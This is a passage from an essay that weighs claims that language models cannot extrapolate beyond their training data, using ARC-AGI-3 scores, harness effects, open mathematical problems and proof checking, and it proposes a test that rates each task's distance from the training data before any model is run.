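The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, designs tests that people can solve without special knowledge. Its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. People can solve all of them, but the best AI score at the release in March 2026 was 0.50%. According to the foundation's later results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

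These scores show that the early 2026 level was not a fixed limit on what language models can do with such games. They don't show that the newer models extrapolate further, because their training data also changed. The foundation keeps the scored games private, but it has published others of the same kind, and developers can train on those or make their own. As the MuSR experiment showed, practice on some problems of a given type can raise accuracy on the rest.

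A second result from September avoids this difficulty. The 62.7% score came from the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves to the game. The same model scored 99.9% with a different harness, which uses OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its context. Its training data were the same in both cases, so they can't by themselves determine which games it solves. A defender of Howard's claim could reply that the better harness let the model collect enough information during the game to make the game familiar, but then the boundary depends on what the model learns while working as well as on its training.

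Open mathematical problems are a different test, because there is normally no published solution for a model to copy. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 open problems in its FrontierMath Erdős test within a fixed budget. Unless a solution had gone unnoticed, this shows that the model can sometimes produce a result that nobody had published. The 66 failures are weak evidence about the training distribution, because those problems, which mathematicians hadn't solved either, may simply be hard.

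In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, with an announcement titled *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI says that the results without such proofs could contain errors, so not all 722 manuscripts can be counted as confirmed. Even when a proof passes Lean's check, mathematicians still have to judge whether the formal statement means what the manuscript claims and whether the result is new. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of problems attempted.

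Search and checking can make such results possible even if the model rarely succeeds on any one attempt. If a model finds a correct proof once in 1,000 attempts, it has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one in 5,000 attempts. A proof checker can pick out the correct proofs, so the system solves the problem almost every time. Without a checker, someone would have to sort through the wrong proofs by hand, on average 4,995 of them. Such a system can therefore be much more reliable in mathematics than in Howard's example of designing new software, where no program can check whether a design is good.

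### When the claim predicts nothing

Proving a new theorem doesn't show that a model has gone beyond its training data in any deep sense, because the proof may combine known steps. In Lean, every step follows from a fixed set of rules, but this is also true when a person writes the proof. If combining known steps always counts as interpolation, then no proof could count as extrapolation, however original it was.

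The same problem affects Howard's wider claim. If every success counts as interpolation and every failure shows that the model has left its data, the claim fits any result. The ARC-AGI-3 scores of 0.50% and 62.7% would support it equally well. Howard's one prediction that could fail is that models do badly at designing things that people haven't already designed many times. Testing it requires a measure of a design's novelty that doesn't depend on whether the model succeeded.

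Bonial and colleagues say their account would be "incomplete" if a model still generalised to new situations after changes to the prompt that rule out help from its training priors. This test is hard to apply to commercial models because their training data are secret. They also limit the account to models that work with text alone and exclude agents and systems with tools, so a result that depends on a game harness or a proof checker can't refute it.

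One of their two positive predictions is also puzzling. They predict that results should change more when the prompt is altered but the task's meaning is preserved than when the surface form is kept but the cue that selects the right priors is disrupted. If the cue drives performance, one would expect disrupting it to have the larger effect.

A fair test would classify the tasks before anyone runs the model. If the training set is open, researchers could rate how closely the nearest training example matches the method each task needs, and have people rate the tasks' difficulty separately. They could then compare near and distant tasks of equal difficulty, using the same tools and number of attempts. A steady decline in accuracy with distance would support the density claim, and a sudden drop at some distance would support a boundary. If accuracy were the same at every distance, Howard's claim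 would be wrong for those tasks.
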